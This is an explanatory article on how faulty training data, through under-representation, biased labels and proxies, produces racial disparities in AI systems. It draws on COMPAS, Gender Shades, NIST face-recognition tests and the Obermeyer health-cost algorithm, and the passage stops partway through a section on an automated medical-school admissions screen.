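# Racial bias from faulty training data in AI systems, and its classification under the principle of fairness

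## What training data are and how a racial disparity is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems sometimes make errors more often for one racial group than for another, or treat one group less favourably. Such a difference in error rates or decisions is called a racial disparity, whatever its cause. Many disparities start in the training data, the examples from which a system learns its behaviour.

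The subject became a public controversy in 2016, when journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that many US states and localities use in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. COMPAS does not use a defendant's race, but they reported that it wrongly marked Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white ones. The argument that followed launched much of the academic field, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*. Other widely publicized cases include the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, a Black man whom face-recognition software had misidentified (Birhane 2026, *Algorithmic Bias*, Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science).

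Ethics codes tend to classify racial bias from faulty training data under fairness, the principle that AI should treat people fairly and without discrimination. Many AI researchers instead describe it as a fault in the data. Understanding how these views differ requires knowing what training data do.

### Learning from examples

A lender that wants to predict which applicants will repay can start from its files on past borrowers. Each file is one training example. It contains features, which are facts the lender will also have about a new applicant, such as income and credit history. It also contains a label, which is the outcome the lender wants to predict, in this case whether the borrower repaid. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning (2023), describes the product of training as a function that takes in a person's features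 and returns a guess at the label.

Training is a search for the function whose outputs come closest overall to the labels in the examples. The method of least squares measures closeness by squaring the difference between the function's output and the label for each example, then adding up the squares. The best function is the one with the smallest sum. The large language models behind chatbots begin their training in much the same way on text, with the next word as the label for the words before it.

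The model learns to judge borrowers from patterns that connect features to labels in the files, including accidental ones, and not from a rule someone wrote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if several past borrowers called Jamila happened to default, a model may treat the name as a sign of bad credit.

Most such models produce a score, which people then turn into a decision. For example, if a model estimates the risk of diabetes from height and weight, the ideal score for someone who is 176 centimetres tall and weighs 68 kilograms is the share of all people of that height and weight who have diabetes. A large dataset might contain enough such people to estimate that share by counting, but if the model used two hundred features instead of two, almost nobody in the dataset would match on all of them. The model would then have to estimate from people who are roughly similar,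 and the estimate gets worse where similar people are scarce.

The threshold is the score above which a system flags, matches or selects someone. If a false alarm and a missed case are equally harmful, and the scores are accurate probabilities, a threshold of one half minimises the total harm. If false alarms are more harmful, the threshold should be higher. The choice depends on how bad each kind of mistake is and for whom, so it cannot be made from training data.

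### Counting mistakes by group

A system that flags people can make two kinds of error. The false positive rate is the share of people it flags out of everyone it should not flag. The false negative rate is the share of people it misses out of everyone it should flag.

Suppose a bank screens two groups of customers for fraud, and each group has 900 honest customers and 100 dishonest ones.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
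|---|---|---|---|
| Honest customers | 900 | 900 | 1,800 |
| Honest customers whom the system flags | 9 | 45 | 54 |
| **False positive rate** | 1% | 5% | 3% |
| Fraudsters | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Fraudsters whom the system misses | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| **False negative rate** | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Correct decisions | 98.1% | 92.5% | 95.3% |

An honest customer in group B is five times as likely to be falsely accused as one in group A. Neither the overall false positive rate of 3% nor the overall accuracy of 95.3% shows this difference. The overall false positive rate is even more misleading when the badly served group is small. If group B had only 100 honest customers and the system flagged 5 of them, the group's false positive rate would still be 5%, but the overall rate would drop to 1.4%. A bank that looked only at the overall rate would think its system had improved.

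Overall accuracy can mislead even when no groups are being compared. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan observe that a program that predicts "no fatal road accident" for every person every year will almost always be right. Such a program is useless for identifying who is at risk.

The false positive rate is the share of honest customers who are flagged, which is 45 out of 900 in group B. It is easily confused with the share of flagged people who are honest, which is 45 out of 115, or 39%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this second quantity in its definition; it is useful, but it measures something different. The word "positive" can also mislead, because it only means that the system's output is yes. A yes is an accusation in fraud detection but good news in hiring, where the false negative does the harm because a suitable candidate loses a job.

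A more serious difficulty is that measuring error rates requires knowing the correct answers, and testers usually take these from the same kind of records that supplied the training labels. If the bank used to investigate group B more closely than group A, its files will list many of A's fraudsters as honest. A model can then match the files equally well for both groups and still be unfair to one of them. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan accept that equal error rates do no good when the label itself reflects injustice, and that in such cases it may be right not to use machine learning at all.

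### Two meanings of "bias"

Statisticians use "bias" without any moral overtone, so a survey can be biased without wronging anyone. *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2022) gives the example of a survey whose sign-up sheet hangs near the top of a notice board, where tall people are more likely to sign it. This is selection bias, meaning that members of the population do not all have the same chance of entering the sample. If the average height is 210 centimetres in the sample and 170 in the population, the estimator bias is 40 centimetres.

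Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996) gives the standard definition of bias in the moral sense. A computer system is biased if it discriminates against some people systematically and unfairly. Discrimination is unfair when the system denies someone a good or an opportunity, or gives them a bad outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. The definition therefore excludes systematic errors that treat nobody unfairly, as well as a single unfair decision that isn't part of a pattern.

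A case from Toronto shows that data can be free of statistical bias and still disadvantage an ethnic group. Stinson recounts that in the 2020/21 school year, school boards in the area assigned online pupils to virtual classrooms in alphabetical order. The boards had not hired enough teachers, and the classes at the end of the alphabet started two weeks late. Most of the pupils whose surnames began with Z were Chinese-Canadian. The list of names contained no errors and was not drawn from a sample that could be unrepresentative, yet children lost two weeks of school because of their surnames, which are closely tied to ethnicity. Stinson also once supervised a university exam in a hall for students at the end of the alphabet. All but one of the roughly 80 students there whose surnames began with Z were Asian, but the grouping did not disadvantage them because their hall had the same desks and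 lighting as the others.

More often, writers mix the two senses. Kasy (2024) criticizes this in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality* and argues that most definitions of algorithmic bias build in the decision-maker's interests, because they count any departure from maximum profit as bias. By that standard, a bank could remove its bias without making a disadvantaged group any better off.

### Race in the records

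To compare racial groups, a tester needs to know which group each person belongs to. Race is a social category, and how a person's race is recorded depends on who asked, when, and what options they offered. The British census records ethnic group and the Brazilian census records "colour or race", while the French census records neither. The US census has recorded race since 1790 but did not let people choose more than one until 2000, as Tang (2026) reports in *Under Trump, census eyes sweeping plan to omit immigrants, race data*. Datasets within one country also differ. Researchers who use US census data often work with codes such as "Black or African American alone", which exclude anyone who also chose another race. Tests of face-analysis software may sort photographs by skin tone, which is not the same as race.

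The choice of racial categories affects the measured disparity. A category such as "Asian" includes people of Chinese, Indian and Filipino descent, among many others, and a system that fails one of these groups can look acceptable when its results are averaged across the whole category.

Some philosophers doubt that a column in a dataset can capture race. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Lily Hu the view that being Black in the United States consists partly in how society treats a person, such as how closely the police watch them. Income and neighbourhood would then be part of what race is, and comparing Black and white people "with everything else equal" would remove part of what is being studied. Others think researchers can still isolate the signals of race and test their effect. Error rates by recorded category are useful on either view, though on Hu's view equal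 rates show less than they seem to.

### Why deleting race does not work

Keeping race out of the data fails as a remedy for racial bias because other features act as proxies for race. *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a course text for Stanford's MS&E 125, calls this remedy the "folk theory of fair machine learning". A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for another. Designers often choose one deliberately, as when a law school uses a test score because it cannot observe legal ability, but proxies for race usually get in without anyone choosing them. A US postcode carries a good deal of information about race because of housing segregation. Even a surname's initial can carry some. Stinson calculated from the 2000 US census that 6.8% of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had a surname beginning with X, Y or Z, against 0.75% of white people.

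Many features that are each only weakly linked to race can together reveal it. If a feature follows a bell curve in each of two equally large groups, and the averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation, guessing a person's group from it succeeds 54% of the time, slightly better than a coin toss. With 100 independent features like this, the guess is right 84% of the time, and with 400, 98% of the time. (For n such features, each with a difference of d standard deviations, the success rate is Φ(d√n/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.) Real features overlap, so accuracy rises more slowly in practice, but a browsing history contains a great many of them. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain that if race helped to predict the label before it was removed from the data, training will tend to reconstruct it from the remaining features and arrive at nearly the same model.

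Deciding which features should count as proxies is harder. A postcode predicts loan repayment partly because it reflects wealth, so it is not a proxy if a proxy must predict only through its link with race. It does count as one if a proxy is any feature whose link with race comes from past discrimination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes both accounts and two others without endorsing any of them.

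Supporters of deleting race tend to overlook that without it nobody can fill in the table of error rates above. Auditors also need national statistics on race to judge whether a dataset resembles the population. In September 2026 the Census Bureau proposed restricting demographic questions in the US census, arguing that the count should be "colorblind". The questions would remain in the American Community Survey, a separate survey, but a specialist told Axios that the census supplies the benchmark (*Trump's census plan could reshape voting maps, eliminate race questions*, 2026). A second proposal would end employers' reports on the race and sex of their staff, which cover roughly 50 million workers, according to *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap* (Grossi, 2026). Contreras (2026) reported in *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline*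 that the fight over the census questions was still going on in November.

### Defect or unfairness?

Several faults in training data can produce a racial disparity. The data may contain too few examples of a group. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study, gave this explanation for the poor results of commercial face-analysis software on darker-skinned women. Labels may be wrong more often for one group than for another, as when arrests are used to measure crime and the police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily. The data may also accurately record unequal treatment, which a model then repeats in its predictions. Finally, the text and images that people post online contain prejudice, which a model can learn.

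Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, gave the engineer's view in 2020, after a tool for sharpening photographs had turned a blurred picture of Barack Obama into one of a white man. "ML [machine learning] systems are biased when data is biased," he wrote, adding that the same system would make everyone look African if it learned from Senegalese faces. Stinson replies that the Toronto school boards had no dataset they could repair without changing the children's surnames. Birhane likewise lists the idea that data are the only cause of bias among the field's "perpetual myths".

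Lending is a harder case for LeCun's view. Suppose a lender's files are complete and correct, and Black applicants have less wealth on average because of earlier discrimination. A model that learns from those files may reject more of them without making any statistical mistake. The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that the bank then has a moral reason not to reject them, because doing so would compound an old injustice, though other reasons may outweigh that one. The model may therefore be unfair even though its data have no defect. In other cases the data are clearly defective, but it is less clear that the result is unfair. Some face-analysis software was trained on photographs of celebrities, learned to treat make-up as a sign of being female, and so did worse on ordinary women. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it "an unsettled question" whether inaccuracies of this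 sort are also unfair, and suggests that the answer may depend on why the flaw arose or how much harm it does. Racial bias from faulty training data raises the same question of whether it is a defect in the data, a breach of fairness, or both.

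## Too few examples of a racial group

A model can make more errors for one racial group because few of its training examples come from that group, even if every label is correct. Training gives each group influence in proportion to its share of the data, so the model tends to learn the rule that suits the larger group. It also has less evidence about the smaller group.

### How the larger group sets the rule

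Training minimises the average loss, meaning the average penalty for wrong outputs. If 90% of the examples come from group A and 10% from group B, the average is a weighted sum:

average loss = 0.9 × (A's average loss) + 0.1 × (B's average loss)

The calculation doesn't use race, but lowering group A's average loss by one unit reduces the total loss nine times as much as lowering group B's by one unit.

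The weighting is harmless when the same rule suits both groups. Suppose instead that a model has to learn which level of a substance in the blood best separates sick patients from healthy ones. The best cutoff is 50 in group A and 60 in group B, but the model can use only one cutoff, c. Suppose also that each group's excess loss, meaning the loss it suffers because c is not its own best cutoff, is the square of the distance between the two. Training then minimises

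0.9(c − 50)² + 0.1(c − 60)²

which is smallest at c = 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 60 = 51.

| Cutoff | A's excess loss | B's excess loss | Average over all examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| **51** | **1** | **81** | **9** |
| 52 | 4 | 64 | 10 |
| 55 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Minimizing the average loss gives a cutoff of 51, which leaves A with an excess loss of 1 and B with 81. Moving the cutoff to 52 would lower B's loss by 17 and raise A's by only 3, but the average would rise because A's loss counts nine times as much. Squared loss is fairly favorable to the smaller group because it penalizes large errors heavily. If the loss were the plain distance, the best single cutoff would be exactly 50 and group B would have no influence on it.

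Ten times as much data in the same proportions would leave the cutoff at 51. Equal numbers from each group, or extra weight on B's examples, would move it to 55. Both groups would then have an excess loss of 25, which is much worse for A than before. A model that could apply a different cutoff to each group would use 50 for A and 60 for B, and neither group would have any excess loss. The harm in this example therefore comes from unbalanced data combined with a model too simple to fit both groups.

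### Noisier estimates from fewer examples

A model with two cutoffs still has to estimate each of them from data. The standard error, which is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. Suppose a measurement has a standard deviation of 15 across individuals. An average over 900 people has a standard error of 15/√900 = 0.5, and an average over 100 people has a standard error of 15/√100 = 1.5. The smaller sample triples the standard error and makes the expected squared loss from estimation error nine times as large (2.25 instead of 0.25).

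The standard error depends on the number of examples from a group, whatever the group's share of the total. A group that makes up 1% of ten million examples still has 100,000, enough to bring the standard error in this example down to about 0.05. Halving the standard error for a group with 100 examples takes 300 more.

Training a separate model for each group would give B its own cutoff, but B's model would have only B's few examples to learn from. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) tried this in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* and found that error rates rose for both groups, because each model had lost the other group's examples. The groups are alike in much of what a model has to learn, so they can usefully share data.

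### When more data will help

Chen and colleagues also offer a way to work out whether more data would narrow a gap. They split each group's error into noise, bias and variance, and add up the differences:

gap = |(noise in A − noise in B) + (bias in A − bias in B) + (variance in A − variance in B)|

Noise is the error that even the best possible predictor would make with the available features. For example, two patients may have identical records, but only one dies. Bias and variance describe what would happen if the model were trained many times on fresh samples of the same size. Bias, in this statistical sense, is the loss from the difference between the model's typical prediction and the best possible one. Variance is the loss that results when the predictions of individual versions of the model scatter around the typical prediction. In the blood-test example, the losses of 1 and 81 are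 bias, and the losses of 0.25 and 2.25 are variance.

More examples reduce variance. A more flexible model can reduce bias, though it usually needs more data to keep variance under control. Reducing noise requires measuring something new. If doctors wrote less about one group's symptoms, a model that reads their notes would make more errors for that group no matter how many notes it had. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, a model without extra information can equalise their error rates only by making avoidable errors for the group that is easier to predict.

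*Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) explains that researchers often cannot estimate bias or noise directly, because both depend on the best possible predictor, which is normally unknown. Variance is easier to estimate, because researchers can retrain the model on different samples of the data and see how much its predictions change.

Chen and colleagues get around part of the difficulty by training on larger and larger subsets and fitting a curve to each group's error:

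error = αn^(−β) + δ

Here n is the number of examples, and the researchers estimate α, β and δ separately for each group. The first term shrinks as n grows. The last term, δ, is the error that remains however much similar data is added. If δ differs between two groups, more of the same data will not eliminate the gap in their error rates. The weakness of the method is that δ is hard to estimate from datasets of ordinary size, where the first term still accounts for most of the error.

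One of their tests used census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The gap between men and women in false negative rates fell by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 examples. The fitted curves implied that even with unlimited data, a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain in false negative rates and about 8 points in false positive rates.

The researchers also compared a model's errors across ethnic groups. They trained it to predict which intensive-care patients would die in hospital, using the words in clinical notes on 25,879 adults at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. White patients made up 70.8% of the dataset, Black patients 8.8%, Hispanic patients 3.4% and Asian patients 2.2%, with the rest recorded as "Other". The model's error was highest for the "Other" group and lowest for Hispanic patients, even though White patients supplied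 most of the data. Differences in death rates did not explain the pattern, since Hispanic and Black patients died at similar rates (10.3% and 10.9%) but the model's error rates for them were very different.

A group's share of the data is thus a poor guide to how well a model will serve it. Larger training sets did, however, lower the error for every group and narrow some of the gaps between them. Because the researchers controlled the training data, this is direct evidence that a shortage of examples caused part of the disparity. They varied the total number of examples but not the ethnic mix, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the majority group's larger share of the data affects the model. The errors also seemed to be levelling off, and some subgroups fared much worse than others, with error rates among cancer patients ranging from 12% to 30% across the ethnic groups.

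### *Gender Shades* and the software that followed

The best-known case of apparent under-representation comes from software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. It began with a student project in which Joy Buolamwini was building a digital mirror to blend her face with that of the tennis player Serena Williams, according to Prospect's *How to make better algorithms* (2022). The mirror's software found an Asian-American colleague's face immediately, but it did not detect Buolamwini's darker face until she put on a white mask.

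In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ in April and May 2017. They first needed suitable test photographs. In one existing test set, Adience, 86.2% of the people had lighter skin. Another, the US government's IJB-A, had 500 people, of whom only 22 (4.4%) were darker-skinned women. If a product misclassified a fifth of those women, the margin of error would be about 17 percentage points either way. A test set with so few examples can therefore hide errors caused by a shortage of examples in the training data.

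Their own test set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, contained 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. About 270 of them were darker-skinned women, enough to reduce the margin of error in the same calculation to about 5 points. Parliaments publish official portraits, and these six had a relatively high share of women. A dermatologist classified each person's skin on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. They used skin type rather than race partly because a single racial category can cover a wide range of skin colours.

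| Error rate, 2017 | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

All three products did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates of up to 34.7%, while the rate for lighter-skinned men never exceeded 0.8%. Skin type alone does not explain the pattern, since Face++ made slightly fewer errors on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men. Reporting results only by skin type or only by gender would have understated the error rate for darker-skinned women.

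Buolamwini and Gebru could not check whether the training data caused these errors, because none of the companies disclosed what data they had used. They did test another possible explanation, that the African portraits were worse photographs. South Africa's parliament had sharp, evenly lit portraits of both lighter- and darker-skinned members. On those portraits alone, the products still misclassified between 23.8% and 36.0% of darker-skinned women, but at most 1.6% of lighter-skinned men, so photographic quality was not the main cause. The researchers suggested that the training data might have lacked certain facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that often go with darker skin, but this was an inference. Prospect states that the software in Buolamwini's mirror failed because it had learned from mostly pale faces, and cites a popular dataset that was 84% white, but reports no experiment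 that tested this explanation.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on newer versions in August 2018. The difference in error rates between the best-served and worst-served groups had fallen from 21 percentage points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from 34 to 3.6 at Face++, and from 34 to 17 at IBM. IBM had reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, against 17% in the retest, because it counted only answers with a confidence score above 99%. Amazon and Kairos, which the first test had not covered, did much worse. Amazon's software misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5%, although neither made any errors on lighter-skinned men.

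The quick improvement shows that the errors were avoidable. It is consistent with faulty training data but does not prove that the data caused the errors. According to a commentary in Communications of the ACM, Microsoft said that it had changed both its training data and its testing practices. An outsider cannot separate the effects of the two changes. The commentary adds that the retest does not prove that the original audit prompted the companies to act.

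In medicine, a shortage of suitable test data could prevent anyone from measuring a disparity. Buolamwini and Gebru pointed out that a program for detecting melanoma had matched experts' accuracy by 2017. But without a dataset that recorded patients' skin characteristics, nobody could tell whether it worked equally well on all skin types.

### False matches in face recognition

Face recognition is a different task from guessing gender, and results for one do not carry over to the other. The software gives a pair of photographs a similarity score and declares a match if the score reaches a threshold. It can make a one-to-one comparison, as when a passport gate checks a traveller against a single photograph, or a one-to-many search, as when police looking for a suspect compare a photograph with a gallery of people. A false positive, which is a match between two different people, can be serious.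 The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States tied to misidentification by such software as of March 2026.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests algorithms that developers submit to it. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes its one-to-many test for demographic differences, which uses 858,098 photographs from application offices to search a gallery of 727,975 lower-quality border-crossing photographs of about 350,000 adults. NIST has no detailed records of ethnicity, so it uses country of birth as a proxy and groups the countries into Eastern Europe, West Africa, South Asia and East Asia. It chose countries with little recent migration from other continents. The results therefore do not directly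 give error rates for, say, Black people born in the United States.

The false positive rate in this test is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that still return a match. NIST sets the threshold so that this rate is 0.2% for East European women. In its examples, the rate is about 19 times as high for West African women and about 200 times as high, or roughly 40%, for East Asian women. Another algorithm keeps every group within three times the rate for East European women, so gaps of this size are not inherent in the technology.

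Part of the 200-fold gap comes from the makeup of the gallery, which contains 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 East European women. A search for an East Asian woman therefore has over three times as many chances of a false match with someone from her own group. Dividing by the size of each group, as NIST does to approximate the rate per comparison, reduces the gap to about 60-fold. The same correction widens the gap for West African women, who are scarce in the gallery. Their rate per comparison is about 4 times that of East European women with one algorithm and about 60 times with another.

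One-to-one tests avoid the complication of the gallery. In *Face Recognition*, a June 2026 talk, the NIST scientist Patrick Grother gave results for one algorithm with a single fixed threshold. Photographs of two different Polish-born men aged 20 to 35 produced a false match about once in 24,000 comparisons. For two Ghanaian-born men of the same age, it was about once in 1,550, or 15 times as often. False matches become more likely in a search, which makes many comparisons. If the software searches by comparing one pair at a time, as much of it does, a search for a young Ghanaian man in a gallery of 1,550 others will produce one false match on average. A gallery of young Polish men would need to hold 24,000 people to do the same. Age and sex can widen the gap. The same algorithm falsely matched Nigerian women over 65 about once in 72 comparisons, according to NIST.

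The rate of missed matches, or false negatives, differs much less between groups than the rate of false positives. In its 2019 report, NIST found that false positive rates often varied by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates often varied by factors below 3. The newer results show the same contrast, though some developers have since reduced the differences. The two errors also tend to have different causes. A camera that underexposes dark skin can make the software miss a true match, which better lighting may fix, but false positive rates vary between groups even when every photograph is a well-lit, front-facing portrait.

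NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes this variation to similarity scores that run higher for some groups than for others, and lists under-representation in the training data as a possible cause. As in the blood-test example, a model trained mostly on European faces would learn the details that tell Europeans apart, some of which may be less useful for telling West Africans apart. Pairs of different West African people would then get similarity scores that are too high, and more of those pairs would pass the fixed threshold.

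The 2025 document says more definitely that false positive rates vary because developers neither train on diverse data nor train their algorithms to equalise the rates. But Grother describes NIST's tests as "black box", meaning that testers see an algorithm's outputs but not how it was built, so NIST has measured the disparities directly but inferred their cause. Slides that NIST presented in 2022 give the inference some indirect support. They note that some Chinese algorithms produce more false matches among Europeans, as one would expect if their developers had trained mainly on East Asian faces. A firmer answer would require training the same algorithm on datasets that differ only in their racial mix.

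### How pooling hospitals can hide a gap

All these comparisons depend on how testers group the results. Suppose software outlines tumours on scans at two hospitals, and the first has a better scanner. At the first hospital, 60% of white patients and 50% of Black patients get a high-quality outline. At the second, the figures are 30% and 20%. If one third of the white patients and two thirds of the Black patients attend the first hospital, the pooled figure is 40% for both groups. The 10-point gap at each hospital disappears from the pooled figures because a larger share of the Black patients used the better scanner.

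Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Who Does Your Algorithm Fail?*, found that pooling data had hidden a gap between ethnic groups in MAMA-MIA, a public dataset of 1,506 magnetic resonance scans of women with breast cancer, drawn from four collections. About 75% of the patients were white, 16% African-American and 6% Asian. Each scan comes with a tumour outline by an expert radiologist and another by a model. The researchers measured how closely the two outlines matched using the Dice score, which runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. They then compared the share of each ethnic group whose scores were in the top quarter.

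The difference between groups was 3.0 percentage points across the whole dataset, and a test of the pooled scores showed no statistically significant ethnic disparity. In ISPY2, one of the four collections, the difference was 10.0 points. A hospital that relied on the pooled figure could conclude that the model treated ethnic groups alike even if it did not for patients like its own.

Pooling can also exaggerate a gap. When Parikh and colleagues measured the distance between the edges of the two outlines, the pooled data showed a significant disadvantage for Asian patients, but the effect shrank by 64% once they adjusted for which collection each scan came from. The same adjustment reduced the ethnic effect on the Dice score, which measures overlap, by only 6%. Differences between the collections therefore accounted for most of the disparity in edge distance but little of the disparity in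 overlap.

The researchers tested whether under-representation caused the gap between age groups, but they did not test this for ethnicity. The model's outlines were worst for women under 40, who made up 23% of the patients. The team trained a new model on 349 patients from each of three age groups. The gap in average Dice score between the best and worst age groups was 0.040, compared with 0.053 for the original model, so most of the gap remained with balanced data. The researchers suspect that younger women's denser breast tissue makes tumours harder to outline, which would count as noise in Chen and colleagues' split.

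The study includes no such experiment for the ethnic gaps, so their cause is still unknown. It can't be inferred from the make-up of MAMA-MIA either, because the original model was trained on other scans.

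## Labels and records that carry past unequal treatment

Label bias is error in training labels that differs systematically between groups. Adding more examples from a racial group does not correct it if the new labels are wrong in the same direction, whereas random labeling mistakes largely cancel out as data accumulate. A model that fits biased labels perfectly will reproduce all of the bias.

The problem is common because organisations often cannot observe the outcome they care about. A court wants to know who will commit another crime, but its files record only arrests and convictions. A hospital wants to find its sickest patients, but may have better records of what they cost to treat. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, give both examples and think label bias is present almost everywhere organisations use predictive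 algorithms.

Even a sensible-looking label can favour one group. Suppose an employer trains a model to find good employees, and counts people as good if they are rarely late. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, points out that if people with an immigrant background live further from work on average, the model will disadvantage them even if they do the job better than their colleagues.

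### Medical cost in place of medical need

US health systems run care-management programmes that offer patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals and insurers use commercial algorithms to help decide who gets one. By 2019, they were applying such tools to roughly 200 million people a year, according to industry estimates.

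Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of the most widely used of these tools, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Outside researchers rarely see more than an algorithm's outputs, but this team also had its inputs, its label and the patients' later medical records. The inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medication and costs, but not race. The label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and those above the 55th were referred to their own doctor for consideration.

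Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, against 3.8 for white patients. Blood tests and blood-pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with equal scores.

Yet the algorithm predicted cost, as its developer had trained it to do, about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. The disparity arose because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Less of the spending on Black patients went to surgery and specialists, and more went to emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, so the researchers considered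 other explanations, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients.

In the study's best-known result, a simulation of removing the bias raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The figure does not come from a retrained algorithm. The researchers replaced a healthier white patient just above the cutoff with a sicker Black patient from below it, and repeated the swap until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The swaps depended on how ill each patient turned out to be, information no algorithm could have in advance.

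Changing the label had a smaller effect. The team trained three new models in the same way on the hospital's data, each with a different label, and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

| Label | Black patients' share of the top 3% | Share of all costs that the top 3% account for | Share of all active chronic conditions that the top 3% account for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
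| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total cost to the number of chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The model became better at finding ill patients, though worse at finding expensive ones. The new label is still imperfect, since someone who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses.

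Doctors reviewed the scores but corrected very little of the racial bias. Of the patients who enrolled in the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 26.9%.

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Because the rest of the model stayed the same, this drop is strong evidence that the original label had caused most of the disparity.

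### How a model picks up the shortfall

Accurate predictions of cost can be unfair when one group receives less care than it needs. Suppose we measure each patient's need by what the right care would cost, in thousands of dollars. Patients in group A receive all the care they need, while those in group B receive only 70% of it. If the programme admits everyone with a predicted cost of at least 8, patients in group A get in with a need of 8, but patients in group B must have a need of at least 8/0.7, or about 11.4. Someone in group B with a need of 10 therefore misses out, while someone in group A with a need of 8 gets a place. More data would not fix this, because group B's costs would still be 70% of its needs.

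The model can produce this gap only if its features help distinguish the groups. Suppose the groups are the same size and equally ill, and the features reveal a patient's need but nothing about group. The model's best prediction of cost is then the average for that level of need, 0.85 times the need, so equally ill patients get equal scores. If the developer adds last year's spending to the features, the model can identify patients who tend to receive less care, and the gap returns.

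The example suggests that a model trained on a biased label may do better with less information. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested this on a synthetic version of the hospital's data that Obermeyer's team had released. They trained two models to predict future cost, one on 150 features, including past spending and demographics, and the other on only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model selected more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and more Black patients.

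### A biased ruler

Biased labels also make tests of a system unreliable when testers take the correct answers from the same records. In the example, someone who compared predicted cost with actual cost would find no error in either group. The hospital's algorithm passed essentially that test, and only a separate measure of health revealed the disparity.

Bad labels can exaggerate a disparity as well as hide one. Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025) call this problem a "biased ruler" in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, a study of age, not race. The study uses the MAMA-MIA breast scans, on which the machine-made tumour outlines were less accurate for younger women.

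The researchers took a model trained on equal numbers of patients from each age group and scored it against the machine-made outlines instead of the experts'. The gap in average Dice score between the oldest and youngest groups rose 40%, from 0.040 to 0.056, although the model and the patients were the same.

The researchers then trained a model on the machine-made outlines and compared its results with the experts' outlines. The difference between the age groups grew to 0.066, which is 66% larger than when the training labels came from experts. Because experts' time is expensive, developers increasingly use one model's output to label data for the next, and this experiment shows how that can widen a gap. The same could happen with racial groups, but the size of that effect cannot be estimated from the figures for age.

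Better labels did not fully close the age gap. Tumours in the youngest group were 66% larger on average and varied more in size. The gap persisted when the researchers gave every age group the same mix of easy and hard scans. They concluded that younger women's tumours are harder for a model to learn to outline.

### The medical school that automated its selectors

A label can also be a record of someone's decision. In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen of St George's Hospital Medical School in London wrote a program to screen applications. He studied how the selectors graded applicants and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores correlated 90–95% with theirs. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection, according to Lowry and Macpherson's *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal.

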